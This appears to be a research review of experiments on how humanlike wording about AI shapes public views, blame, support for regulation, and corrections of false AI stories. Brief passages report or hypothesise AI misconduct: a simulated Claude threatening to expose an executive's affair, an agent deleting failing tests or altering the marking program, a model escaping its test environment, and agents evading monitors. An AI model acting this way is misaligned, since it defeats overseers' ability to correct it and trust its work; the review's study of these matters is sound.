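They looked for verbs that people associate with human activity, as in "AI is being used to craft content", and for sentences that make AI the actor, as in "AI is producing content". "AI is crafting content" has both features, and "AI is being used to produce content" has neither.

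### An experiment with five reading packets

Hou and colleagues recruited Americans with no background in computer science and randomly gave each person one of five packets. Each packet contained three articles and ran seven or eight pages. Two packets explained language models, and two explained recommendation systems, the software that suggests products or films. For each topic, one packet used human wording and the other used mechanical wording. The fifth packet, Doomsday, contained warnings about AI, including an account of a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

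Participants answered nine questions about what they had read. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right, which left 815 of the original 900.

Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who was responsible when AI contributed to harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace human workers, how far testing could make it safe, and whether its effect on society was good or bad. The researchers turned the answers into 13 outcomes and compared how much each group had changed. This table gives the average change on three of them, in points on a five-point scale:

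| Packet | People | Fear of losing control | Confidence in safety testing | View of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, mechanical wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, mechanical wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
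| Doomsday | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Fear of losing control appears to have fallen in every group, probably because the questions changed. Before reading, people considered mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they considered stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Fewer people are likely to agree with the stronger statements, whatever they have just read. The groups can still be compared fairly because they all answered the same questions.

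The wording made very little difference. The fear score fell by an average of 0.52 points after human wording and 0.55 points after mechanical wording, a gap of 0.03. The paper's figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.12 points.

### What the Bayes factors show

Hou and colleagues judged such gaps with Bayes factors. An ordinary significance test can give researchers grounds to reject the idea that wording has no effect, but it can't give them grounds to accept it. A Bayes factor can do either, because it compares how well two rival hypotheses predicted the results:

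Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the results if wording has no effect ÷ probability of the results if it has one

For fear of losing control, the Bayes factor was 7.14, meaning the results were about seven times as likely if wording has no effect as if it has one. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at 7.14 ÷ (7.14 + 1), or 88%. By convention, a factor between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive, one above 3 is moderate evidence, and one above 10 is strong evidence.

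When the researchers pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI would match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. When they analysed the technologies separately, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes for language models and ten for recommendation systems. The results for the remaining outcomes were inconclusive.

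These results depend on the researchers' guess about how large an effect wording would have, which they need to calculate how probable the data are if there is one. Hou and colleagues chose an eighth of each scale, or half a point on a five-point scale, and called it small but meaningful. But their figures imply that people's changes in fear had a standard deviation of around 0.75 points, so half a point is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is between medium and large. A hypothesis that predicts effects of that size will fit the data worse than "no effect" even if the true effect is small.

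The researchers also repeated the analysis for each technology with the expected effect halved, and described the results as "generally consistent". That description is generous, because the number of outcomes that favoured no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. Nearly all the others became inconclusive, and none gave even moderate evidence that wording matters.

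### How small an effect the experiment could detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people they need in each group is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the effect size. A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 gives a real effect of size *d* an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

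The experiment compared 366 people who read human wording with 352 who read mechanical wording, which is about as informative as two groups of 359. The smallest effect it could reliably detect was therefore *d* = √(15.7 ÷ 359), or about 0.21 standard deviations. It would have had only about a 27% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1. For language models alone, where the groups had 175 and 162 people, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.31.

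Reading a single packet that describes AI in human terms therefore probably doesn't have a medium-sized effect on people's views of AI, but it could have a small one. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and add that repeated exposure could have a larger effect.

### What the Doomsday packet changed

The Doomsday readers became more negative about AI's effect on society, by 0.40 points, and less confident in safety testing, by 0.32. The Bayes factors were about 147,000 and 37, so chance is a poor explanation for either change. A single reading session can therefore change opinions, which makes the tiny differences between the wordings more informative. Because the researchers did not change the packet's wording, it is unclear whether the warnings themselves or their vivid language caused the changes.

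The Doomsday result on loss of control was inconclusive. The researchers compared the group's answers with its earlier answers to milder questions, which made any rise in fear hard to see. The group's score fell less than any other group's, and about 0.2 points less than the average for people who read about language models. This suggests the packet made people somewhat more afraid of losing control, but the evidence is weak because only 97 people read it.

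Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a program counted the human terms they used. Doomsday readers used more of them afterwards, with a Bayes factor of 2.671. The paper calls this "strong" evidence, but by its own convention anything below 3 is inconclusive, and its next paragraph calls a slightly larger factor, 2.893, "weak" evidence. With a factor of 2.671, someone who started out 50% confident that the packet had changed how people write would end up only 73% confident.

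### Trust and belief in a machine mind

An earlier experiment on trust also found no overall effect of wording. Inie and colleagues invented eight pairs of products, such as two online health services, and described each product in both human and mechanical terms. Their 954 participants, mostly in South Africa and Britain, saw one product in each pair described in human terms and the other in mechanical terms, then chose the one they would trust more. They were no more likely to choose the product described in human terms. The combination of product type and kind of human wording seemed to matter more than human wording alone. The study dates from 2024, and people now have much more experience of AI products.

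Longer presentations of AI as human-like can lead people to see it as having greater mental capacities. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch either no video or one of three short videos about language models. One video explained how the models predict the next word, one suggested practical uses, and one presented the models as companions that might connect with people. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions. The average rating was 2.76 among people who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. A second experiment, with 604 people nine months later, reproduced the effect.

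The companion video didn't make people trust language models more. Its viewers rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.77 among people who saw the video on practical uses. In the second experiment, people answered factual questions with the help of an invented chatbot. They relied on it about equally whichever video they had seen, except that those who had seen the video about predicting words relied on it less when its answers contradicted themselves.

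These videos differed in content as well as wording, so the results don't contradict the null results from experiments that changed only the wording. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask whether AI was dangerous. Viewers who decide that language models have intentions might find them more threatening, or just more appealing as companions.

### Who gets the blame

There is better evidence that wording affects judgments of responsibility than that it affects judgments of risk. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, for $432,500 and said that it was "not the product of a human mind". But a Paris collective called Obvious had selected, printed and sold the picture, apparently using lightly adapted code by the artist Robbie Barrat, who received none of the money.

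Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave about 320 people a story that described the AI either as a tool used by an artist or as an artist itself. When the story described the AI as an artist, people assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had developed the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The technologist also got more of the blame when the picture broke copyright law, which matters to critics who fear that describing AI as an agent protects AI companies.

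Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, reported the opposite for a company. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. In a statistical model that allowed for students' experience with AI, the first version reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company. But the company's raw average was slightly higher in the first version, at 72 out of 100 compared with 69. The AI's average was almost the same in both versions. In the model, the first version increased the responsibility assigned to the AI only among students with little experience of AI. These results depend so much on the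 analysis that a larger study is needed to confirm them.

Hou and colleagues found that wording had no apparent effect on judgments of responsibility, with Bayes factors between 6 and 7.5 in favour of no effect. Their participants read about AI in general and then judged separate incidents, described to everyone in the same words. Epstein and colleagues instead changed the wording of the story that people were judging. Agentic wording may therefore affect whom readers blame for the event in a news story without changing their view of AI as a whole.

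How independently an AI acted also affects whom people blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the human more than the AI when the AI had little independence, and blamed the AI more when it had a moderate amount. If an agent really acted with little supervision, readers who blame it may be responding to the facts.

Calling AI an employee may make people less careful at work. BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, reports a randomised experiment in which this framing shifted accountability away from individuals and made them worse at reviewing work. But HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the framing had little effect on most managers. It reduced error detection by about 16%, compared with calling the AI a tool, among the roughly 23% of managers whose companies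 already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. An effect that appears only in a subgroup is more likely to be due to chance.

### Building a machine to seem human

Inie and colleagues distinguish describing a system in human terms, as when a journalist writes that a chatbot "decided" something, from building it to seem human, as when a company gives a chatbot a name, a face and a friendly manner. Studies of human-like design can't show that news wording changes beliefs.

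Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or "bot#156", and wrote in a warm or a mechanical style. Afterwards people rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice. The warm style raised the rating of how human it seemed by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the photo raised it by about 0.20, but the name made no difference.

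Overall, people who rated the chatbot one point more human perceived slightly more risk (about 0.08 points), although the researchers conclude that seeming human lowers perceived risk by raising trust. These people scored 0.218 points higher on trust in the chatbot's competence, and each point of that trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk, a reduction of about 0.07. But among people with equal trust in its competence, those who rated the chatbot one point more human perceived 0.154 points more risk.

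The eight designs also didn't produce significantly different levels of trust. Nobody randomly assigned how human the chatbot *seemed* to each person, and people who already trust chatbots may be quicker to see them as human. The risk in question was losing money on an investment, and a person could take advice from "David" and still worry that AI will escape human control.

### When agentic wording is accurate

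Removing an agentic verb can make a sentence false. Suppose programmers tell an AI agent to make their software pass its tests, and it deletes the tests that fail. "The agent deleted the tests" is accurate, but "the agent was used to delete the tests" wrongly suggests that someone wanted them deleted. "The agent produced a sequence of file operations" is true, but it leaves out the deletion, which readers need to know about.

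The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the most practical way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals, which he called the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives his example that predicting a chess program will move its queen because it "wants" to protect her is much easier than working through its code. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents treat one another, defends its use of words such as "deceiving" on these grounds. Its researchers report that they could predict the second half of a run far better when they inferred the agent's goal from the first half. They make no claim about what, if anything, the agent experiences.

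Readers who conclude that the agent is trying to pass by any means will expect it to alter the marking program once the tests are locked. Readers who know only that the software malfunctioned have no reason to expect this and may underestimate the risk.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and argues that, on Dennett's view, the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents is good evidence that they are agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* rejects this inference because the intentional stance is a way of predicting behaviour and assumes nothing about what a system is. The paper suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits.

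A commentary from the Oxford Internet Institute recommends calling AI simply a "tool", on the grounds that an agent is something that acts with forethought. This dispute is partly about definitions. As Brookings notes, early AI researchers used "agent" for any system that selects actions in an environment to score well on some measure, which doesn't require forethought. Newspaper readers are more likely to think of the everyday meaning.

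The most useful reply to defenders of agentic wording is that some words need extra evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) accepts that terms for human intentions can reasonably describe AI, but argues that "deception" requires a system to mislead somebody while privately keeping an accurate picture of the truth. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date has misled its user but not deceived them. The Facebook bots that pretended to want worthless objects are a better candidate for deception, since each bot had a list of what the objects were worth to it. Researchers could test this by changing the list and seeing whether the pretence changed to match.

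*Position* (2026) makes a similar complaint about research on AI "scheming" and "self-preservation", where the terms sometimes suggest intent that the experiments can't establish. *Trilemma* concedes part of the point, reporting that its researchers often find it hard to tell whether an agent held a particular belief or acted intentionally, even when they can read its written reasoning. A reporter who has seen the logs can therefore safely write that an agent deleted the tests, but would need evidence about what it was hiding from its makers to write that it plotted to fool them.

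## Finding out whether coverage changes support for regulation

A person can finish an article more worried about AI and still not want a new law. They may doubt that rules could restrain companies in other countries, or expect the government to write bad ones. Others already wanted strict rules before reading, so the article can't turn them into supporters.

Support can also change when worry doesn't. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 British working-age adults use generative AI. Those who did felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policies. Researchers therefore have to ask people about regulation itself to find out how coverage affects support for it.

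### What predicts support

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed AIMS, a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. They scored each person's perceived risk from responses to four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction. They also scored trust in AI companies, in AI systems and in the government's ability to regulate AI. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much support for regulation differed between people who were one standard deviation apart on one score but alike on the other scores and in traits such as age and politics.

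| Score | Support for slowing AI development | Support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for regulation. Trust in government predicted support only after adjusting for people's views of the companies and their products. Without that adjustment, the correlation was close to zero, because people who trusted the government to handle AI tended to trust the companies too.

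Bullock and colleagues found that people who more often came across AI systems, or stories about them, were slightly less supportive of slowing AI down. That difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for trust. Their main table shows a positive link in the full analysis, but the figure is identical to the one for trust in government, so it is probably a copying mistake. Their exposure score combines using AI with reading about it, so it is a poor way to measure the effect of news.

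Support for regulation could also affect people's answers about risk, because someone who wants AI banned out of dislike for technology companies may agree with any statement that makes AI sound dangerous.

Newer and larger surveys match AIMS on risk but not on trust. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. Trust in government and left-right ideology made no significant difference. The result on trust may differ because AIMS asked about slowing or banning AI and about the government's power to regulate it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analysed the 2023 German survey *Current Questions on AI*, did link support for legal requirements to political alignment, as well as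 to whether people thought existing policy was adequate.

Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of invented regulatory plans and asked which they preferred. The plans varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose plans that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other two features.

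### How much support particular rules have

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. The share wanting more had risen six points since December 2025. Even among people who love the technology, 57% wanted more regulation. When respondents picked the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts and 33% included a new federal agency. Another poll that autumn, described in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), found that 74% of voters favoured regulation by a bipartisan agency.

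Support for specific proposals can be higher or lower than support for regulation in general. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and only 16% would stop states from regulating AI.

The results also depend on which options a poll offers. Voters in that poll preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred them to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But when the only choices were a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. A headline saying that most voters want a ban would be misleading, because most preferred safety standards to a ban.

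### Experiments that measured support directly

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly gave 2,142 Americans an encouraging text, a discouraging text or no text. The encouraging text said AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. The discouraging text said adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. Everyone then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100.

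Support for regulation averaged 42 among people who read nothing. The discouraging text raised it by 5.4 points, and the encouraging text lowered it by 4.2. The paper's abstract presents both changes as findings, but the evidence for the decrease is weak. Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction and therefore give *p*-values half the usual size. Even so, the decrease was not significant at the 0.05 level (*p* = 0.069). The increase was significant (*p* = 0.027), though it would have narrowly missed the threshold on a two-sided test. The gap of nearly 10 points between the two groups of readers is too large to attribute to chance.

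The paper's figures imply that answers had a standard deviation of about 50 points, so each text moved support for regulation by roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The texts changed the underlying belief about whether AI would help or harm the environment about five times as much, by +21 and −29 points. Support also moved more for a policy closer to the text's subject. The encouraging text, which was about buildings, raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points.

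Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans. One group read an article about catastrophic AI that emphasized the danger, a second read one that emphasized efforts to prevent it, a third read a mixture, and a fourth served as a comparison. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. About 9% of its readers called the risk of extinction "extremely high", against 2% of the comparison group. An automatically generated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, reports this effect but also states that a hopeful tone creates more support for regulation, which the original write-up does not back up.

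Roniger's master's dissertation tested three articles, each with a different tone, and all three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Roniger attributes the hopeful article's lead partly to readers finding it more credible and thinking that regulation would work. Fear was still associated with more support, and the fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Roniger also noticed that Republicans perceived more risk but supported regulation less. The study used only one article per tone, and Roniger warns that it tested too many things.

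In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, 64% of people who read no political statement thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Reading a pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one raised it by 4, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement also promised policies, so readers were reacting to a politician's programme as well as to a forecast. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education.

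People may also want rules for everyone without changing their own behaviour. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* reports an experiment on 993 people in which information that unrestricted AI tools could erode quantitative skills shifted beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations. The information had almost no effect on demand for them but increased support for collective restrictions, perhaps because parents don't want their child to be the only one without the tools.

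Campaign and advocacy organisations also test messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at three of them, surveyed 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme must come last even if every message raises support for regulation. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, for example, did raise concern. The ranking also depends on wording because each theme had only three messages, and one odd line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

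Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends combining the themes. Its focus groups responded well to a story that began with present problems such as jobs, moved to an OpenAI model escaping its test environment, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups can suggest which messages to test, but without a comparison group they can't show that a message changed anyone's support for a law.

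### Turning an effect size into a share of the public

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations sounds negligible, but it can be worth several points in a poll. Suppose that people's underlying support for government action on AI follows a bell curve, and that everyone above some cut-off answers yes. If 64% answer yes, the cut-off is 0.36 standard deviations below the average. If coverage then raises everybody's support by 0.1, the cut-off is 0.46 below the new average, and 68% are above it:

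new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.64) + 0.1) ≈ Φ(0.46) ≈ 0.68

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement moved people from 64% to 68%, an effect of about 0.1. By the same method, their pessimistic statement had an effect of about 0.19.

The rise applies only to people who read the text, so the national figure would move much less. The calculation also assumes that support follows a bell curve. If nearly everyone were firmly for or against regulation, few people would be close enough to the cut-off for the same shift to change their answers.

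The starting point matters too:

| Share who say yes before | After a shift of 0.1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 4 points |
| 64% | 68% | 4 points |
| 86% | 88% | 2 points |
| 95% | 96% | 1 point |

With support for the off switch at 86%, few opponents are left to persuade, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Rating scales have the same problem, since someone who has already chosen 7 out of 7 can't report becoming more convinced. An experiment that finds no effect on support for a very popular rule may therefore have missed a change in how strongly people feel.

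In the first experiment in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story, with an AI's help, about their own life after cuts to science funding. Compared with reading an expert's story, this made the issue feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations but raised support for funding by only 0.16. The second experiment, about a cyberattack on satellites, replaced the questions with 0–100 sliders to leave more room for higher answers. The risk felt closer by almost the same amount (0.38), but support for protective measures rose by 0.54. The new scale may explain some of the difference, and the new subject the rest.

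### From stated support to law

Coverage could also affect policy by making people care more about rules they already favour. Navigator Research asked Americans to name the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. The cost of living was still far ahead at 61%. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public doesn't treat an issue as important, institutions and powerful groups mostly decide the outcome.

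They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and rose only in August 2025, amid news stories linking chatbots to suicides. This fits the idea that news makes people interested in regulation, but search volume doesn't measure support for it.

Few people act on their stated support. In Battiston and colleagues' study, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about automation and AI, but only about 3% signed one when given the link. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign. Voters may also have no obvious party to support, since Labow reports that 39% of Americans trust neither party to handle AI well. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach, which stresses innovation and leaves much to companies, is the furthest from public preferences,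 including those of Americans.

Officials may respond to news themselves, or treat it as a sign of what voters will soon ask about. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) tested a narrower influence on local officials, a prompt to think about children born in their community today. The prompt did not significantly change their views on whether AI would be good or bad for the country by 2100.

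Politicians sometimes repeat exaggerated claims. In March 2023 the US senator Chris Murphy wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry", and computer scientists including Melanie Mitchell objected. Nobody had programmed the chemistry in by hand, but the model learned it from the text its makers trained it on, not by deciding to study it.

A senator's post about a false story is weak evidence that the story changed a law. To show that it did, researchers would have to find the story in a hearing transcript or committee report, check it against its source, and show that the law would have been different without it. The last step is the hardest, because a politician who already favours a bill may pick the story as an illustration. To help with this step, researchers could compare drafts from before and after the story appeared and interview the staff who wrote them.

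## Correcting false stories about AI

A correction tells people that a claim they may have seen or heard is false, and why. Melanie Mitchell and other computer scientists issued one when they objected to Senator Murphy's post about ChatGPT and chemistry. Psychologists have tested corrections since at least the 1990s. Most of their experiments concern invented accidents, health myths or conspiracy theories, so applying the results to news about AI involves some guesswork.

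### Why a bare denial often fails

People who accept that a claim is false often go on using it, which psychologists call continued influence. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes the usual test. People read about a made-up event, for example a warehouse fire. One message gives a detail, such as gas cylinders stored in a cupboard, and a later message retracts it. Researchers then ask questions such as why there was so much smoke. Many people who know about the retraction still mention the cylinders, and retractions usually reduce such answers only slightly.

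Some experiments find that false claims have less influence after they are corrected. In one from *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, 56 people read a false claim and its correction, and another 56 read only the correction. The two groups relied on the false claim about equally, and both relied on it less than 54 people who read it uncorrected. But with groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so some influence may have remained.

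One explanation for why false stories still influence people after a correction is that people remember an event as a chain of causes. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* explains that a denial can remove a cause from the chain without replacing it, so people fall back on the old one. People may also remember the claim but not that it was false, or forget whether the claim or the correction came from the better source.

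In the false story about Facebook's bots, each event causes the next. The bots invented a language, the engineers panicked, and they shut the bots down. Someone who learns only that there was no panic no longer knows why the bots were stopped. The true reason fills that gap, because bots nobody could understand were useless for bargaining with people.

Supplying the true cause weakens a false story's influence but usually doesn't eliminate it. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* cites an experiment by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues in which a correction worked better when it included an alternative explanation, though participants still referred to the false one. An early study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert found that an alternative explanation eliminated the false claim's influence, but later researchers have rarely found the same.

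Explaining how a mistake came about doesn't seem to help a correction as much as explaining what caused the event itself. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) told some people that a false claim came from deliberate deception and others that it came from an honest error. They found no evidence that either explanation worked better than just identifying the claim as false. An account of how the Facebook story travelled from Co.Design to Inquisitr to the Indian press is therefore useful to editors, but it probably won't change readers' beliefs much.

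### Warning people in advance

False claims are hard to correct once people have absorbed them, so some researchers try to prepare people in advance. Inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people weakened examples of misleading arguments so that they recognise stronger ones later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulative techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users, and "Bad News", a game in which players write misinformation. The paper proposes that lessons on AI should likewise let people experience a system's failures. This is reasonable, but the evidence it draws on comes from other kinds of persuasion.

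Warning people about misinformation may lead them to see tricks everywhere and disbelieve true reports as well. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested this in July 2026. Some participants learned the strategies that misinformation uses and practised on three claims, with feedback. Others received a different briefing or none. Everyone then rated how believable they found 20 claims, 7 true and 13 false. The main measure was the discernment gap, the average rating of the true claims minus that of the false ones. As the title indicates, the briefing improved people's judgement without making them more cynical.

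The gap between belief in true stories and belief in false ones is a better measure than belief in false ones alone. Suppose a lesson lowers the average rating of false stories about AI from 60 to 40, and of true ones from 70 to 50. People believe the false stories less, but the gap is still 10 points, so they are no better at telling the two apart. They have become more dismissive of both, which makes them more likely to reject an accurate report of an agent evading its monitors.

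### Whether corrections backfire

Journalists used to be warned against repeating a myth in order to correct it. The theory was that repetition makes a claim familiar, and people tend to believe familiar claims, so a correction could leave more people believing the myth than before. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found little evidence for this. Its literature review identified only one clear demonstration, an unpublished study of a flyer listing "myths vs. facts" about the flu vaccine. Thirty minutes after reading the flyer, people misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts.

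The layout of a correction also seems to matter less than people once thought (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021, *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*). An editor can therefore state a false claim about AI clearly enough for readers to recognise it, and spend more time on the content of the correction than on whether the myth or the fact comes first.

### How well corrections of science stories work

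In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies on correcting misinformation about science. They concluded that the attempted corrections were "on average, not successful". The average effect was *d* = 0.19, which was not statistically significant. After they fixed some coding errors, it fell to 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26), based on 245 effect sizes from 75 studies. Many people read the meta-analysis as evidence that correcting science news is nearly pointless.

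That reading is wrong because the average combines the progress a correction made with the progress still needed. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to judging a diet. Someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five has made progress, but scoring the five lost pounds as +5 and the five remaining pounds as −5 gives an average of zero, as if the diet did nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI story. Suppose that people rate how likely it is that an Air Force drone killed its operator in a test. They start at 10 out of 100, rise to 50 after reading the false story, and fall to 30 after the correction:

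- correction effect: 50 − 30 = 20 points, counted as +20
- persistence effect: 30 − 10 = 20 points, counted as −20
- average: 0

The correction removed half the damage, but the pooled result is zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, which appeared in the same journal as the meta-analysis.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the pooling. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so combining them let the researchers use all the data to study which conditions help. They said they had used "debunking" to mean both what a correction achieves and what it leaves behind. But they estimated the effect of corrections alone at *d* = 0.39 (interval 0.28 to 0.50) and wrote that they had never suggested corrections had no effect.

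Corrections of science stories work, with a small to medium effect. Simmons's separate analysis gave 0.48 for the correction effect and 0.39 for the misinformation that remained, which suggests that a typical correction leaves about as much of the misinformation's influence as it removes. Simmons advises against quoting even these figures, because the studies differ too much for an average to describe any of them. The true effect may also be smaller than 0.39. Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers had left studies of ineffective corrections unpublished, since the weak results expected by chance were missing.

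Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original code on the original data and reproduced the main result. Their own analysis gave a Bayes factor of about 1.4 in favour of an effect, which is inconclusive. But the rerun used the same pooled measure, so it can't resolve Simmons's objection.

The conditions in which corrections worked better are more useful to a newsroom than the average effect. According to papers citing the meta-analysis, corrections did better when they were detailed, when the subject was not politically polarised, and when people already knew something about it. These findings come from comparing studies, not from randomised tests, so other differences between the studies could explain them. Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI less than about many subjects, which should help corrections. But only 28% of Americans surveyed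 by the Searchlight Institute knew how a chatbot answers a question, so most readers will not follow a correction that assumes they understand how a language model works.

### Lessons about AI and conversations with it

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to read a correction of a specific false story about AI, such as the Facebook panic or the Moltbook plot. Researchers have instead tested general lessons about AI, and whether chatbots can correct beliefs about other subjects.

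*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a trial of an interactive lesson in which people play a language model going through training. Afterwards, the 141 people who took the lesson scored 55.2 on an AI literacy questionnaire and the 133 in the control group scored 51.4, a medium-sized difference of about 0.58 standard deviations. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, 0.43 points after the lesson and 0.37 in the control group. The researchers suggest this may be because both groups learned about AI's limitations.

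*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested interactive lessons on several AI topics. People who took the lesson on language models rated their own AI literacy at 3.56 before and 3.77 after. Those who read static material on language models also improved significantly. On another topic, even people who had no AI tutorial improved significantly, by 0.09 points, so some of the gain may come from answering the same questions twice.

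Both studies asked people to rate themselves, which measures confidence, and people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. The Searchlight questions would be a better test because researchers could count how many people stop believing that a chatbot looks up answers in a database. Understanding next-word prediction better also might not protect people from a false story about Facebook's engineers, although the 2025 video about it did make viewers somewhat less reliant on a chatbot that contradicted itself.

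Conversations with a chatbot have produced bigger changes in belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they found convincing. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. *Just the Facts* (2026) compares three such experiments, two by Costello and colleagues and a new one. The conversations lowered belief by 17.0, 12.8 and 13.2 points more than the control conditions did.

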